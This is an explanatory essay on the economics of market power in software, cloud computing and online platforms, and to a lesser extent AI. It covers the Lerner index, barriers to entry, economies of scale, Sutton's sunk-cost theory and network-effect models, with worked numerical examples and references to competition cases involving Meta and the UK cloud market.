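# Economies of scale, network effects and automation as sources of market power in software, cloud and AI

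## What is market power, and why does a firm's size matter?

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, for a long time without losing its customers. The competitive level is what customers would get if several capable sellers competed for their business. The only food stall inside a stadium has some market power. It can sell a hot dog for twice the price charged across the street because customers would have to leave the stadium to buy one elsewhere. Almost every firm has a little market power, since it can raise its price slightly without losing all its customers. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) focuses on firms that have a lot of it and keep it.

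Software, online platforms and cloud computing (the renting of computing power and storage over the internet) have long had very large sellers. *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2002) reports that around 2000 Microsoft supplied 94% of operating systems for personal computers and Intel 82% of their processors. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that in 2024 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each held between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area. Google, in third place, had 5% to 10%. Economists disagree about why size should protect such firms from competition.

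### Costs, networks and barriers

A bakery's rent is a fixed cost, because it does not change with the number of loaves sold. The flour and labor for one more loaf make up the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit or one more customer. A sunk cost is one the baker cannot recover on closing the shop. Most of the oven's cost is not sunk, since another baker will buy it, but the cost of a sign with the shop's name on it is. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) explains why sunk costs matter for competition. If newcomers have no sunk costs, they can enter whenever prices are high, take some profit and leave without loss, and in theory that threat alone keeps an established seller's price close to its cost.

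A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it produces more. If a bus trip costs $200 to run, the cost per passenger is $200 with one person aboard and $4 with fifty. Software is an extreme case, because nearly all of the cost comes before the first sale.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the classic example being the telephone. The gain can also come through suppliers, because studios write more games for a console that more people own. Evans and Schmalensee aptly describe network effects as scale economies "in consumption rather than production", but the phrase can blur two different things. Economies of scale lower the seller's cost, while network effects raise what buyers are willing to pay, and a firm can have either without the other.

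A switching cost is the money, time or risk involved in moving to a rival, such as the work of transferring standing payments and updating saved card numbers when changing banks. A barrier to entry is anything that lets established firms earn high profits without attracting new rivals. For example, a city's cap on taxi licenses protects the drivers who already hold them from new competitors.

### The Lerner index and why it misleads for software

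Abba Lerner proposed the standard measure of market power in 1934, while still a graduate student. Elzinga and Mills (2011), in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, trace its history. The index is price minus marginal cost, divided by price:

Lerner index = (P − MC) / P

The Lerner index measures market power as the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost, divided by the price. A baker who sells a loaf for $4 when one more loaf costs $3 to make has an index of 0.25. The index is zero for a firm that sells at marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes small relative to the price. For a firm that charges its most profitable price, the index also equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. The index is therefore higher when fewer customers leave after a price increase.

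Lerner was concerned with the loss to society when a high price prevents sales that would benefit both buyer and seller. Suppose a program costs $0.10 to supply to one more customer and its maker charges $20. Someone willing to pay $5 goes without it, although both sides would gain from a sale at $1. His index measures how far the price is from the level at which no such sales are lost.

For the program just described, the index is 19.90 divided by 20, or 0.995, almost the highest possible score. Suppose the program cost $50 million to write. If the maker sells 2 million copies, it collects $39.8 million above marginal cost and loses $10.2 million. If it sells 10 million copies, it makes $149 million. The score is 0.995 either way, because the formula leaves out the $50 million. To score zero, the maker would have to charge $0.10 a copy, and it would then recover none of the $50 million.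 Elzinga and Mills call marginal-cost pricing in such industries "neither feasible nor desirable". In their view, the index is a better guide to a firm's freedom to set its own price than to its ability to sustain monopoly prices.

An American court reached much the same view about photographic film in a 1995 case. The Department of Justice's economist estimated that the elasticity of demand for Kodak film was 2, which gives a Lerner index of 0.5 and a price of twice the marginal cost. The court declined to treat this as proof of market power, because the film business had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost left out. By the same reasoning, an index of 0.995 for software is not proof of market power either.

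The formula doesn't work for free products because it divides by the price. Search engines and social networks charge users nothing and earn their money from advertisers. Franck and Peitz (2022), in *Market Power of Digital Platforms*, explain that the index needs adjusting for such two-sided platforms because each extra user on one side is valuable to the other. A searcher who brings in $30 of advertising a year is worth serving for free, whether the search engine has many rivals or none.

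### What authorities examine instead

Competition authorities therefore look at whether a firm earns profits above its cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere for a similar risk. Unlike the Lerner index, this test includes the $50 million. The OECD's background note *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022) suggests that the stability of profits over time can be more informative than their level, since high profits may merely reflect high fixed costs and low marginal ones.

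Evans and Schmalensee raise a serious objection to treating high profits as a sign of market power. They argue that many technology markets are a series of races in which most entrants lose everything. Suppose that ten firms each spend $50 million on developing a new kind of program and only one succeeds. The winner must earn $500 million for the ten as a group to break even. That is ten times what the winner spent, but before the race no firm could have expected more than its money back. On this view, a leader's high profit reflects the risk it took, and the next race may wipe it out, as when Lotus 1-2-3 displaced the spreadsheet VisiCalc and then lost its own lead to Microsoft Excel. Evans and Schmalensee grant that nothing guarantees further races, and in office software the races seem to have stopped. In 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft has significant market power in several products,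 including the suites that contain Word and Excel, because customers are unable or unwilling to switch away. The argument from risk therefore justifies a few years of high profits much better than it justifies decades of them.

Losses, like profits, can be a misleading measure of market power. A platform that expects network effects may charge little at first to build a user base and raise its prices later. Franck and Peitz therefore warn against treating early losses as proof that a platform lacks market power.

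American courts have not settled how much weight to give profits as evidence of market power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and lost in November 2025. The FTC had cited Meta's profits above its cost of capital, but the judge answered that superior technology or returns on investment might explain them, according to Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a law firm's summary. The FTC also argued that Meta shows more advertisements to users who are unlikely to leave. The judge found that this established only that Meta can price above marginal cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). The Lerner index has the same weakness as evidence of market power, since it also measures only the markup over marginal cost.

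Kirkwood (2026), in *The New Limits on Antitrust*, argues that courts have become too reluctant to infer monopoly power from high profits. He thinks a firm that prices far above its costs for many years very probably has monopoly power, and that economists have become good at estimating economic profits from accounting profits. The larger the margin and the longer it lasts, the stronger the inference. Such margins seem a good reason to investigate, but an authority has to look at entry and switching to find out what protects the profits.

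In the Meta case, there was evidence that people moved between Meta's apps and rival services, while the British cloud inquiry found little switching. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose by more than use of other apps. When India banned TikTok in 2020, use of Facebook and Instagram rose. An outage of a few hours can't show whether people would leave for good, but TikTok had also drawn users from Meta's apps after it entered the American market in 2018. In cloud computing, the CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Low switching alone is ambiguous, because satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found technical and commercial obstacles to leaving, large sunk investments required of any new entrant, and returns well above the cost of capital at Microsoft and AWS for a number of years. It concluded that both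 firms have significant market power.

Authorities still calculate market shares, and American courts typically want at least 60% before they find monopoly power. But a share shows a firm's position at only one moment. Under Britain's newer regime for digital markets, the CMA must look five years ahead before it can call a firm's market power "substantial and entrenched", according to its *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works*.

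### Bain's and Stigler's barriers to entry

In 1956, the economist Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined it as a cost that a newcomer must bear and established firms do not. Economies of scale can therefore be a barrier under Bain's definition, but they are not one under Stigler's if the newcomer can use the same technology on the same terms.

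A model in Schmalensee's paper, given here with illustrative dollar figures, shows why the choice of definition matters. A program costs $50 million to write, all of it sunk, and almost nothing to supply. A single seller would take in $100 million over the program's life and clear $50 million. If a second firm spends $50 million on an equally good program, competition lowers the price by a third, and each firm takes in about $44 million. The second firm would lose about $6 million, so it stays out, and the first keeps charging the monopoly price. Stigler would find no barrier to entry here, since both firms face the same cost. Bain would find one, since the first firm can charge the monopoly price without attracting a competitor. The result depends on the cost of entry relative to the size of the market. In a market twice the size, the second firm would clear about $39 million and enter.

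American courts have used both definitions. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, cite a 1984 case against AT&T in which the court treated the need for large capital outlays as a barrier. They also cite an insurance case two years later in which another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barrier. Antitrust practice has mostly followed Bain, and Schmalensee thinks it should, because the practical question is whether new firms would undo a price rise.

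McAfee and Mialon argue that scale economies deter entry only when switching costs are high, because the established firm may find it profitable to cut its output once a newcomer arrives, which leaves room for both. Schmalensee's model is a counterexample. In it, the first seller does cut its output and customers switch freely, but the second seller still loses money because the market is too small for two. McAfee and Mialon's argument is stronger in a larger market, where the newcomer's survival depends on whether customers will switch.

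### Three explanations for dominance

Economies of scale, network effects and the automation of operations are competing explanations for why a few firms lead in software, cloud computing and online platforms. With economies of scale, the leader spreads its fixed costs over more customers than any other firm. With network effects, the leader's product is worth more to each user because so many others use it. With automation, software does the recurring work of serving customers, such as billing or repairing faults, so a firm can grow tenfold without hiring ten times the staff.

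Economies of scale, network effects and automation would all lead to large firms, so the size of the leading firms doesn't show which one gives them market power. A better test is to imagine a rival with an equally good product but few customers, and ask why it would fail.

If scale is the explanation, the rival fails because it has too few buyers to cover its fixed cost. Like the leader, it has spent $50 million on its program, but its 100,000 buyers at $20 each bring in just under $2 million above marginal cost, against $199 million for a leader with 10 million buyers. It must charge far more or lose money. But this disadvantage shrinks with every customer it wins, so a patient investor could fund its losses until it has enough customers, unless the market is too small for two firms or switching costs keep customers from moving.

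Network effects can make a rival fail even if an investor covers all its losses. Even a flawless messaging app is less useful to you than the one your friends already use, and it stays that way while each of them waits for the others to switch. In its 2026 guidance on market investigations, the CMA notes that the need to attract many customers can make entry costly and risky, but that customers may benefit from belonging to a larger network. Sometimes network effects are strong enough that one firm takes the whole market, which economists call tipping.

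Automation explains how one firm can serve so many customers, but not why a smaller rival cannot do the same. The rival is held back only if the tools cost too much for a small firm to justify building, which makes automation a case of economies of scale, or if the leader has learned something from running the service that the rival cannot quickly buy.

People often mistake two other advantages, switching costs and data, for these. Switching costs do not depend on a firm's size. The nuisance of changing banks, for example, protects a village bank as well as a national one. A firm has a data feedback loop if more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The rival in the test then no longer starts with an equally good product.

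## How do economies of scale in software differ from those in a factory?

A factory's average cost falls only until it reaches a certain size, whereas a program's keeps falling for as long as it gains users.

### Where a factory's savings come from

Some of a factory's savings from scale come from spreading fixed costs over more units. A large plant can also divide its work more finely, with people and machines that each do one task all day.

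Geometry also lowers unit costs in a factory. A storage tank twice as long, wide and high as another holds eight times as much, but its walls take only about four times as much steel. Engineers' rule of thumb is that the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so doubling a boiler's capacity raises its cost by about 52% and lowers the cost per unit of capacity by about a quarter.

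Large buyers often get lower prices from their suppliers. Joe Bain's encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* treats this saving separately from those that reduce the resources used in production. The product still takes as much steel and labor as before, so society gains nothing unless the buyer passes the lower price on.

Workers get faster with practice, and managers find better routines. This learning depends on how much a plant has made since it opened, not on how much it makes now, so a small old plant can have learned more than a large new one.

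### Why a factory's savings run out

Specialized machines come in certain sizes. A press that can stamp a million car doors a year would sit idle most of the time in a plant that needs 200,000. Once a plant is large enough to keep its biggest machines busy, growing further means buying a second press and a second paint line, so average cost stops falling. The smallest output at which average cost reaches its lowest level is called the minimum efficient scale.

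Distance can also make growth expensive. A cement works that already supplies every builder nearby has to truck a heavy, cheap product farther to sell more of it. Many economists have argued that management can raise costs too, since a very large company needs more layers, rules and meetings. Bain was not convinced. He found that the largest firms in some industries had higher costs than somewhat smaller ones, but he attributed this to special circumstances, not size.

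Bain also found that in 14 of 20 American manufacturing industries in the early 1950s, one plant of efficient size would have supplied no more than 7.5% of its national or regional market. The share did not exceed 25% in any of the 20. Running several plants saved a firm 2% to 4% in half of the 12 industries for which he had data, and nothing in the other half. Yet many leading firms were at least four or five times as large as efficiency required, and some were more than twenty times as large. Pollock (2005) reports in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* that Scherer and Ross tentatively reached a similar conclusion about American manufacturing in a 1990 review.

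These figures are old, and the efficient size of a plant changes with technology. For example, estimates collected in an FTC working paper show that a mill rolling steel into slabs had to handle at least about 4 million tons a year to reach its lowest cost. Continuous casting, a newer way of making slabs, needed only 1 to 3 million tons in the 1970s. Iron making still required a larger scale, which limited how far a complete steelworks could shrink.

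### The same $100 million spent on software

Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 million, a marginal cost of $50 per unit, and capacity for one million units. At full capacity its average cost is $150 per unit. Making two million units requires a second plant, so the average cost is still $150. A program might also cost $100 million to write, but only $0.10 to supply to each user.

| Units sold or users | Factory: average cost | Program: average cost |
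|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $150 (one plant) | $100.10 |
| 2 million | $150 (two plants) | $50.10 |
| 10 million | $150 (ten plants) | $10.10 |
| 100 million | $150 (100 plants) | $1.10 |

A manufacturer with ten full plants has no cost advantage over a competitor with one, but a software firm with 10 million users spends $90 less per user than a competitor with one million.

However, the advantage shrinks as both firms grow. Going from 10 million users to 100 million saves $9 a user, but going from 100 million to a billion saves only 90 cents. A rival can therefore break even with fewer users than the leader, as long as it has enough to cover the cost of its program at the going price. That takes about 5 million users at $20 but about 20 million at $5. Unlike a factory's efficient size, which depends on its machines, a software firm's break-even size depends on price, so the leader can raise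 it by cutting its own price.

Price competition is also more dangerous in software. When every factory is full, buyers outbid one another for the limited output, so the price can rise well above the $50 marginal cost. If it stays below $150, owners stop replacing worn-out plants until the price rises again. Because a program never runs out of copies, two firms selling identical programs can undercut each other down to $0.10, and at that price neither recovers any of its $100 million. Software firms therefore have a strong reason to make their products different from their competitors'.

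### When one supplier is cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Serving 100 million users with one program costs $110 million. Serving them with two programs costs $210 million, because each firm pays to write its own. The market for the factory's product is a natural monopoly only when it is small. If buyers want one million units, one full plant makes them for $150 million and two half-empty plants make them for $250 million. If buyers want two million, two firms with one plant each can make them as cheaply as one firm with two plants.

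Water pipes and electricity grids are the usual examples of natural monopoly, and governments often own them or regulate their prices. Even when a single seller can produce something at the lowest cost, buyers may pay more than they would if a competitor held the price down. If 100 million users each paid $20 for a program that costs $110 million to write and supply, they would pay $2 billion in total. A second firm would spend another $100 million writing much the same program, but if competition lowered the price to $15, users would save $500 million.

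A second program can also be worth its cost because people want different things. Suppose 50 million of the users would value a program designed for their line of work at $5 more than the general one. The gain of $250 million would exceed the $100 million it costs to write. If only 10 million users felt that way, the gain would be $50 million, and one program would be better.

### Sutton's theory of sunk costs

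A market's size should therefore affect how many firms it can support. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains how, and Sheldon's *The Biotechnology Sector* (2008) works through the algebra. The theory begins with exogenous sunk costs, which the technology determines and every entrant must pay, such as the price of a plant of efficient size.

Firms first decide whether to pay the sunk cost, F, and those that have paid it then compete for customers. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total, S, on the product over its life, and N identical firms have entered. In a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to produce, the gap between price and marginal cost is 1/N of the price. Each firm has sales of S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying for its entry. New firms keep arriving until those earnings only just cover F, which gives:

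N = √(S / F)

The number of firms is the square root of the ratio of the market's size to the sunk cost of entry. If entry costs $100 million, a market worth $1.6 billion has room for four firms and one worth $6.4 billion has room for eight. The number of firms doubles each time the market grows fourfold, so each firm's share keeps falling as the market grows.

Fewer firms can survive when price competition is fierce, and only one can if sellers of identical programs would undercut each other down to marginal cost. Competition is milder when products differ, so more firms can survive. One firm may also own several varieties that separate firms could have sold. The theory therefore gives only a minimum level of concentration for each market size, and actual markets can be more concentrated.

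Sunk costs are endogenous when firms choose how much to spend, usually on research or advertising, to make buyers willing to pay more. Suppose a feature costs $30 million to develop and lets a seller charge each user $1 more. It isn't worth adding for 10 million users, but with 100 million users it brings in $100 million, so the leaders add it, and a firm that doesn't will lose users to them. As the market grows, more features become worth adding, and competing costs more. If the market grows from $1.6 billion to $6.4 billion while each firm's sunk cost rises from $100 million to $400 million, the formula still gives four firms.

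This result depends on firms being able to improve quality through fixed spending. To give better service, a hotel has to hire more staff for each guest, so a chain with a million guests gets no more for its money than one with a thousand. The result also fails if extra research soon stops making the product noticeably better, because the leading firms then stop increasing their research spending and market growth brings in new firms again.

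Buyers must also be willing to move from one kind of product to another. Sheldon explains that in Sutton's later work, an industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms if its products are poor substitutes for one another. By that reasoning, dental, legal and shipbuilding software can remain in different hands, because spending more on a dental program won't attract shipyards. A general search engine is much the same product for everyone, so heavy spending on it can win users from every competitor at once.

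Sutton compared 20 food and drink markets across six countries. One later test, Román's *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (2010), used data from Chile. In most kinds of shops, concentration fell as the local market grew. In supermarkets, which probably advertise more, it did not vary with market size. The theory predicts this pattern, although shops are very different from software.

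Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A firm that has already paid for its plant has little to gain by closing it, as long as the price covers its running costs. Similarly, a software firm with an aging program can go on selling it at any price above $0.10, but it can't stay a serious competitor for long without paying to match its rivals' improvements.

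### Marginal cost is low, not zero

Calvano and Polo (2021), in *Market power, competition and innovation in digital markets*, call very small marginal costs a typical feature of digital markets, though people often describe software's marginal cost as zero. Each user of an online service needs storage and computing power, some users phone for help, and business customers may expect a salesperson to visit. Some services also pay for content. If a music service owes record companies 70 cents of every dollar it collects, growth does not reduce that share.

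Suppose these costs add up to $5 a user instead of $0.10. Average cost is then $15 with 10 million users and $6 with 100 million. The larger firm still has an advantage of $9 a user, but its costs are 60% lower than the smaller firm's instead of 89%. A small rival with another advantage, such as cheaper support, has a better chance of making up the difference.

Some costs rise with the number of users, but more slowly. *Digital Platforms and Antitrust Law* (Hylton, 2019) contrasts Google's engineers with the moderators who remove offensive material. Once the engineers have built the search engine, the cost to Google is largely the same however often people use it. Google needs more moderators as it gains users, but their number grows more slowly than the number of users. Automation can turn some of these recurring costs into fixed ones. However, running an AI model adds a noticeable cost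 for every answer, and a cloud provider has to keep building data centers as demand grows.

The law also affects marginal cost. Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Hylton calls this a subsidy that has helped platforms expand. Without it, each additional user would bring more legal risk and more material to check, making growth less attractive.

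### Did scale or misconduct make the largest platforms dominant?

Hylton attributes the dominance of the largest platforms "not to anticompetitive conduct but to economies of scale". Their engineers are a fixed cost, and each user's data help improve the service for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise lists the spreading of development costs as one reason for concentration in AI. ITIF, an American technology think tank, goes further in *Why the U.S. Economy Needs More Consolidation, Not Less* (2024), urging governments to remove rules that keep firms too small in industries where scale is an advantage.

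The argument has some merit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. With costs like those in the table, one would expect a market with a few very large sellers even if every firm behaved perfectly.

But Hylton counts the benefits of data as economies of scale, and in a footnote he adds traditional network effects, so his claim is partly about data and networks. He also accepts that platforms may break the law by taking newcomers' ideas, buying young rivals or refusing access to data, although he thinks existing antitrust law can deal with this. Scale and misconduct can go together, because a firm in a market with room for only one has much to gain from keeping others out.

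The more serious objection is that economies of scale can explain why a market has one large firm, but not why it is always the same firm. According to the theory of contestability, the threat of entry alone restrains a single seller, and Stiglitz (1987) describes how this applies to industries with economies of scale. If a leader with 100 million users charges $20, then on this theory an entrant with an equally good program can charge $10, take all the users and have the same average cost as the leader had, $1.10.

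But, as Sheldon notes, the result holds only if sunk costs are exactly zero, and this entrant has sunk $100 million. If the leader cuts its price to just above $0.10, the entrant loses almost all of that, so an equally good rival has reason to stay out.

A rival with a better program is in a stronger position. Suppose users value its program at $3 more than the leader's. Even if the leader cuts its price to $0.10, the entrant can charge just under $3.10 and win all 100 million users. It then collects almost $300 million above marginal cost, for a program that cost $100 million to write. In a market of this size, any improvement worth clearly more than $1 a user is enough to recover that cost. With a billion users, the threshold falls to 10 cents. The leader can make itself harder to beat by spending more on quality, as in Sutton's theory, but then it stays ahead because its product is better.

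Some long leads may be largely a matter of chance. *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* (Sutton, 2004) compares 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from sugar to photocopiers, over more than 20 years with a benchmark in which market shares drift at random and leaders have no special advantage. The benchmark predicted that over 15 years the second firm would overtake the leader in about 15 of the 45 industries, so about two-thirds of leaders would stay ahead of their nearest rival even without an advantage. The second firm actually overtook the leader in 11 industries, which is within the range that chance would produce.

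Another of Sutton's tests, which covered only 18 industries, did suggest that leaders last somewhat longer than chance would predict. He found no single cause. Margarine makers kept stable shares because they quickly copied one another's new varieties, while the lead in cash registers repeatedly changed hands as the technology changed. In the four most concentrated industries no leader lost its place, but the chance benchmark also predicts this when the leader is very far ahead. The benchmark doesn't explain how a leader got so far ahead, which is the harder question about a platform with most of its market.

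Calvano and Polo call it incumbency advantage when a leader's existing users keep out an entrant with a better product. Economies of scale alone can't produce this in the example above, since all 100 million users would move for a gain of $3. Something else has to hold them back, such as the cost of switching or not knowing anyone who uses the new service yet.

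## How do network effects concentrate a market, and when do they fail to?

If each user gains $3 by switching to a better program, however many others use it, they will switch one by one. With a network effect, the program is less useful to the first users than to later ones, so everyone may stay with the old product even if they would all be better off switching together.

### Direct, indirect and local network effects

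A network effect is direct when users want to reach one another, as with telephones. It is indirect when users benefit from what other users attract, such as more games for a popular console. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), an early and influential paper, describes how foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew the carmakers' repair networks were thin.

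Many indirect network effects link the two groups of customers in a two-sided market. *Network Effects in Action* (Yoo, 2020) uses the example of credit cards. Cardholders want shops that accept the card and shops want cardholders, but neither group benefits directly from having more members of its own.

A network effect is local when users benefit from particular other users rather than from the total number of users. Someone looking for dinner in Boston gains nothing from a restaurant in Chicago. Evans and Schmalensee (2017), in *Network Effects*, describe how the restaurant-booking service OpenTable almost failed while signing up restaurants all over the United States, then recovered by concentrating on individual cities. Local effects can be direct, as among friends, or indirect, as between diners and restaurants.

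A data feedback loop, by contrast, needs no contact between users.

### Katz and Shapiro's model

In Katz and Shapiro's model, several firms sell equally good products, and buyers care how many other people will use the one they choose. The model has four steps:

1. Buyers form an expectation of how many users each firm will have.
2. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking those expectations and its rivals' sales as given. Prices follow from the amounts on sale.
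3. Each buyer compares the products. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y expected users.
4. The outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectations turn out to be correct.

Suppose there are two firms with no costs. The keenest buyer would pay $20 for a product that nobody else used, and each $1 off the price brings in another million buyers. A network of 14 million adds $22 to the product's value for each user, one of 25 million adds $30, and one of 34 million adds $31. The model then gives these results:

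| What buyers expect | Sales | Price | Profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A gets every user | A: 25 million; B: none | $25 | A: $625 million; B: none | $312.5 million |
| The firms share users equally, on separate networks | 14 million each | $14 | $196 million each | $392 million |
| The firms share users equally, on connected networks | 17 million each | $17 | $289 million each | $578 million |

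In the first row, the products are identical, but every buyer values A's at $30 more than B's because they expect A to have 25 million users and B to have none. A charges $25, so B would have to pay people more than $5 each to take its product. B sells nothing, as buyers expected, but it would have won if they had expected it to.

Katz and Shapiro compare network effects with fixed costs, since both can leave a market with few firms. A large enough fixed cost makes a second firm impossible, but in their model of network effects an equal split among any number of firms is always one possible outcome. Which outcome occurs depends on what buyers expect, and the model does not explain how buyers form those expectations. Much of the later disagreement is about who or what sets them.

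### A leader with 60 million users

Suppose each user of a free messaging service gains $1 for every million other people on it. The leader has 60 million users. A newcomer has only 5 million, but its product is better, which is worth $20 to each user. Staying with the leader is worth $60, while moving alone is worth $25 ($5 from the newcomer's users and $20 from its better product), so no one moves. If all 60 million moved, each would get $85, a gain of $25 per person and $1.5 billion in total. The newcomer's original 5 million users would also gain $60 each, or $300 million in total.

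Both outcomes sustain themselves, because once everyone has moved, nobody would go back alone to an empty service. Each million people who move make the leader's service worth $1 less and the newcomer's worth $1 more, so the $35 gap shrinks by $2. The tipping point comes when 17.5 million have moved and both services are worth $42.50. After that, the newcomer's service is worth more, and every departure gives the leader's remaining users more reason to leave. The newcomer's critical mass, the size beyond which its growth continues on its own, is therefore 22.5 million users. Without a better product it would need 32.5 million, half of the total.

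A leader that falls below the tipping point can lose its users as fast as it gained them. Evans and Schmalensee compare this to a dying shopping mall, where a drop in visitors causes shops to close, which drives away more visitors.

### What makes it easier to leave

The example assumes that everyone uses one service at a time, but many people keep several messaging apps on a phone, which economists call multi-homing. Suppose a user would pay $3 to avoid the inconvenience of a second app, and the newcomer's 5 million users cannot be reached through the leader. Adding the newcomer's app is then worth at least $5 to the user, which exceeds the $3 inconvenience even if nobody else adds it. Once all 60 million have added it, they can drop the leader without losing any contacts. Evans and Schmalensee think this is how AOL, MSN Messenger, Friendster, MySpace and Orkut declined. Multi-homing is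 less common where the second product is expensive. For example, few people carry two phones to get the apps made for each.

Compatibility removes the problem. If the two services exchanged messages, as telephone companies connect each other's calls, users of either could reach all 65 million people. Staying would be worth $65 and moving alone would be worth $85, so each user would move to the better product without waiting for others.

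Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to favor it. In the table, Firm A earns $625 million with the market to itself but only $289 million if its network connects with Firm B's. B can't pay A to agree, because the two firms together would earn $578 million, less than A earns alone. Buyers would gain $265.5 million from the connection, while the firms would lose $47 million in total. This difference is the main argument for rules that make large networks connect.

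A small firm can sometimes connect without the leader's consent. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software made for IBM's. Small firms can also cooperate. Sony's Betamax video recorders came out first and took a large early lead, but the rival VHS format won. Yoo reports that many scholars credit this partly to cooperation among the firms that backed VHS, to which JVC licensed the format. When several firms are about the same size, they usually want to connect with one another. If one of five equal firms cut itself off, its customers could reach only a fifth of all users, while customers of the other four could reach four-fifths if those firms stayed connected.

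Differences in taste can give a newcomer its first users. Anyone who values the newcomer's product at more than $55 above the leader's will switch even if nobody else does. If 6 million people switch, the newcomer has 11 million users, the leader has 54 million, and an advantage of $43 is now enough to make someone switch. Switching continues if enough people value the newcomer's product at between $43 and $55 more than the leader's. If nobody does, it stops, and the market keeps two firms of unequal size. American Express had 88% fewer cardholders than Visa and Mastercard and about 30% fewer merchants, yet it handled more than a quarter of American credit card transactions by serving people who spend a lot.

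Users also care about some contacts much more than others. Suppose $50 of the $60 comes from ten close friends and $10 from everyone else. If a user and those ten friends move together, each gets about $71, without needing 17.5 million strangers to agree. Real circles of friends overlap, so switching is seldom this easy, but a newcomer that wins over one school or office at a time has a much smaller problem than the earlier example suggests.

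The example follows Metcalfe's law in assuming that every additional user is worth as much as the last. The law is based on the number of possible connections in a network, which is 1 for two people, 6 for four and 28 for eight. If every connection is equally valuable, the value to each user grows in proportion to the size of the network. An alternative based on Zipf's law assumes that each further contact matters less, so the value to each user grows only with the logarithm of size. If the leader's 60 million users were still worth $60, the newcomer's 5 million would then be worth about $52 instead of $5. With its better product, the newcomer's service would be worth $72, and users would switch even if no one else did.

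The evidence on whether Metcalfe's law or Zipf's law fits better is mixed. Yoo cites studies of Facebook's growth that favor Metcalfe's law and a study of the stock market value of 38 companies that favors Zipf's. He doubts that any one formula fits every business. Metcalfe conceded that a user able to reach 50 million people might not have much to say to each of them.

Beyond some size, extra users can make a service worse by adding spam, noise and more to search through. Suppose each million users adds $1 to the service's value up to 40 million and takes away $1 after that. The leader's service is then worth only $20, less than the $25 a user would get by moving alone, so users start to leave without having to agree to move together.

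Finally, a newcomer can pay people to move. The first person needs a little over $35, but the payment falls as the gap closes. If the newcomer paid each person just enough at the moment they moved, reaching the tipping point would cost about $306 million, far less than the $1.8 billion users would gain.

### Does a lead last?

Evans and Schmalensee argue that network effects do not necessarily create permanent monopolies. A magazine called eBay "unstoppable" in 2001, but by 2016 eBay's revenue was about 7% of Amazon's. Orkut was India's most popular social network, with millions of users, when Facebook arrived in 2006 with none, but four years later Facebook led. Evans and Schmalensee say that believers in winner-take-all markets conclude that nobody can displace today's successful firms because those firms have network effects. But a leader may be ahead because it is more efficient or more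 inventive than its rivals.

These cases refute the claim that network effects always protect a leader, but they don't show how often leaders fall, because a list of failures leaves out the leaders that survived. Orkut also had only millions of users in a country of more than a billion people, so Facebook could grow by signing up people who had no network to leave. A newcomer has a harder task once nearly everyone has joined the leader. Even when one leader replaces another, the market may be as concentrated as before. Evans and Schmalensee accept that indirect network effects could make some markets natural monopolies with high barriers to entry.

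Users can also abandon an old network too readily. When the first million people leave the leader in the example, each of the 59 million who remain loses $1, and the people leaving have no reason to consider that $59 million loss. If a new service suits only some users, those who leave can gain less than the others lose. Economists call this excess momentum, and they call the opposite failure, in which users stay with an inferior network, excess inertia. Yoo stresses that economists cannot tell from theory alone which will prevail in a given market.

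### Can clever pricing solve the problem?

The early sceptics Liebowitz and Margolis argued that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. A network's owner gains when it grows, and so has a reason to pay for that growth. Weyl and White (2014), in *Let the Right “One” Win*, show how the owner could do this through pricing.

In the example, the newcomer could guarantee every user a net gain of $61, however many others join. With only 5 million users, its service is worth $25 to each, so it would pay each user $36 to switch. With all 65 million, the service is worth $85, so it would charge $24. Staying with the leader is never worth more than $60, so each user does better by accepting, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts at once, the newcomer never pays the subsidy. The leader could make a similar promise, but its service is worth at most $65 a user, while the newcomer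 can offer up to $85.

Weyl and White call this insulation, because the price protects users from one another's choices. They conclude that in the models they studied, network effects alone never lock a market into an inferior product, no matter how strong. Simpler strategies sometimes work too. A two-sided platform can charge one side very little and recover the money from the other. Alibaba and Tencent built up their Chinese taxi apps by subsidizing both drivers and passengers.

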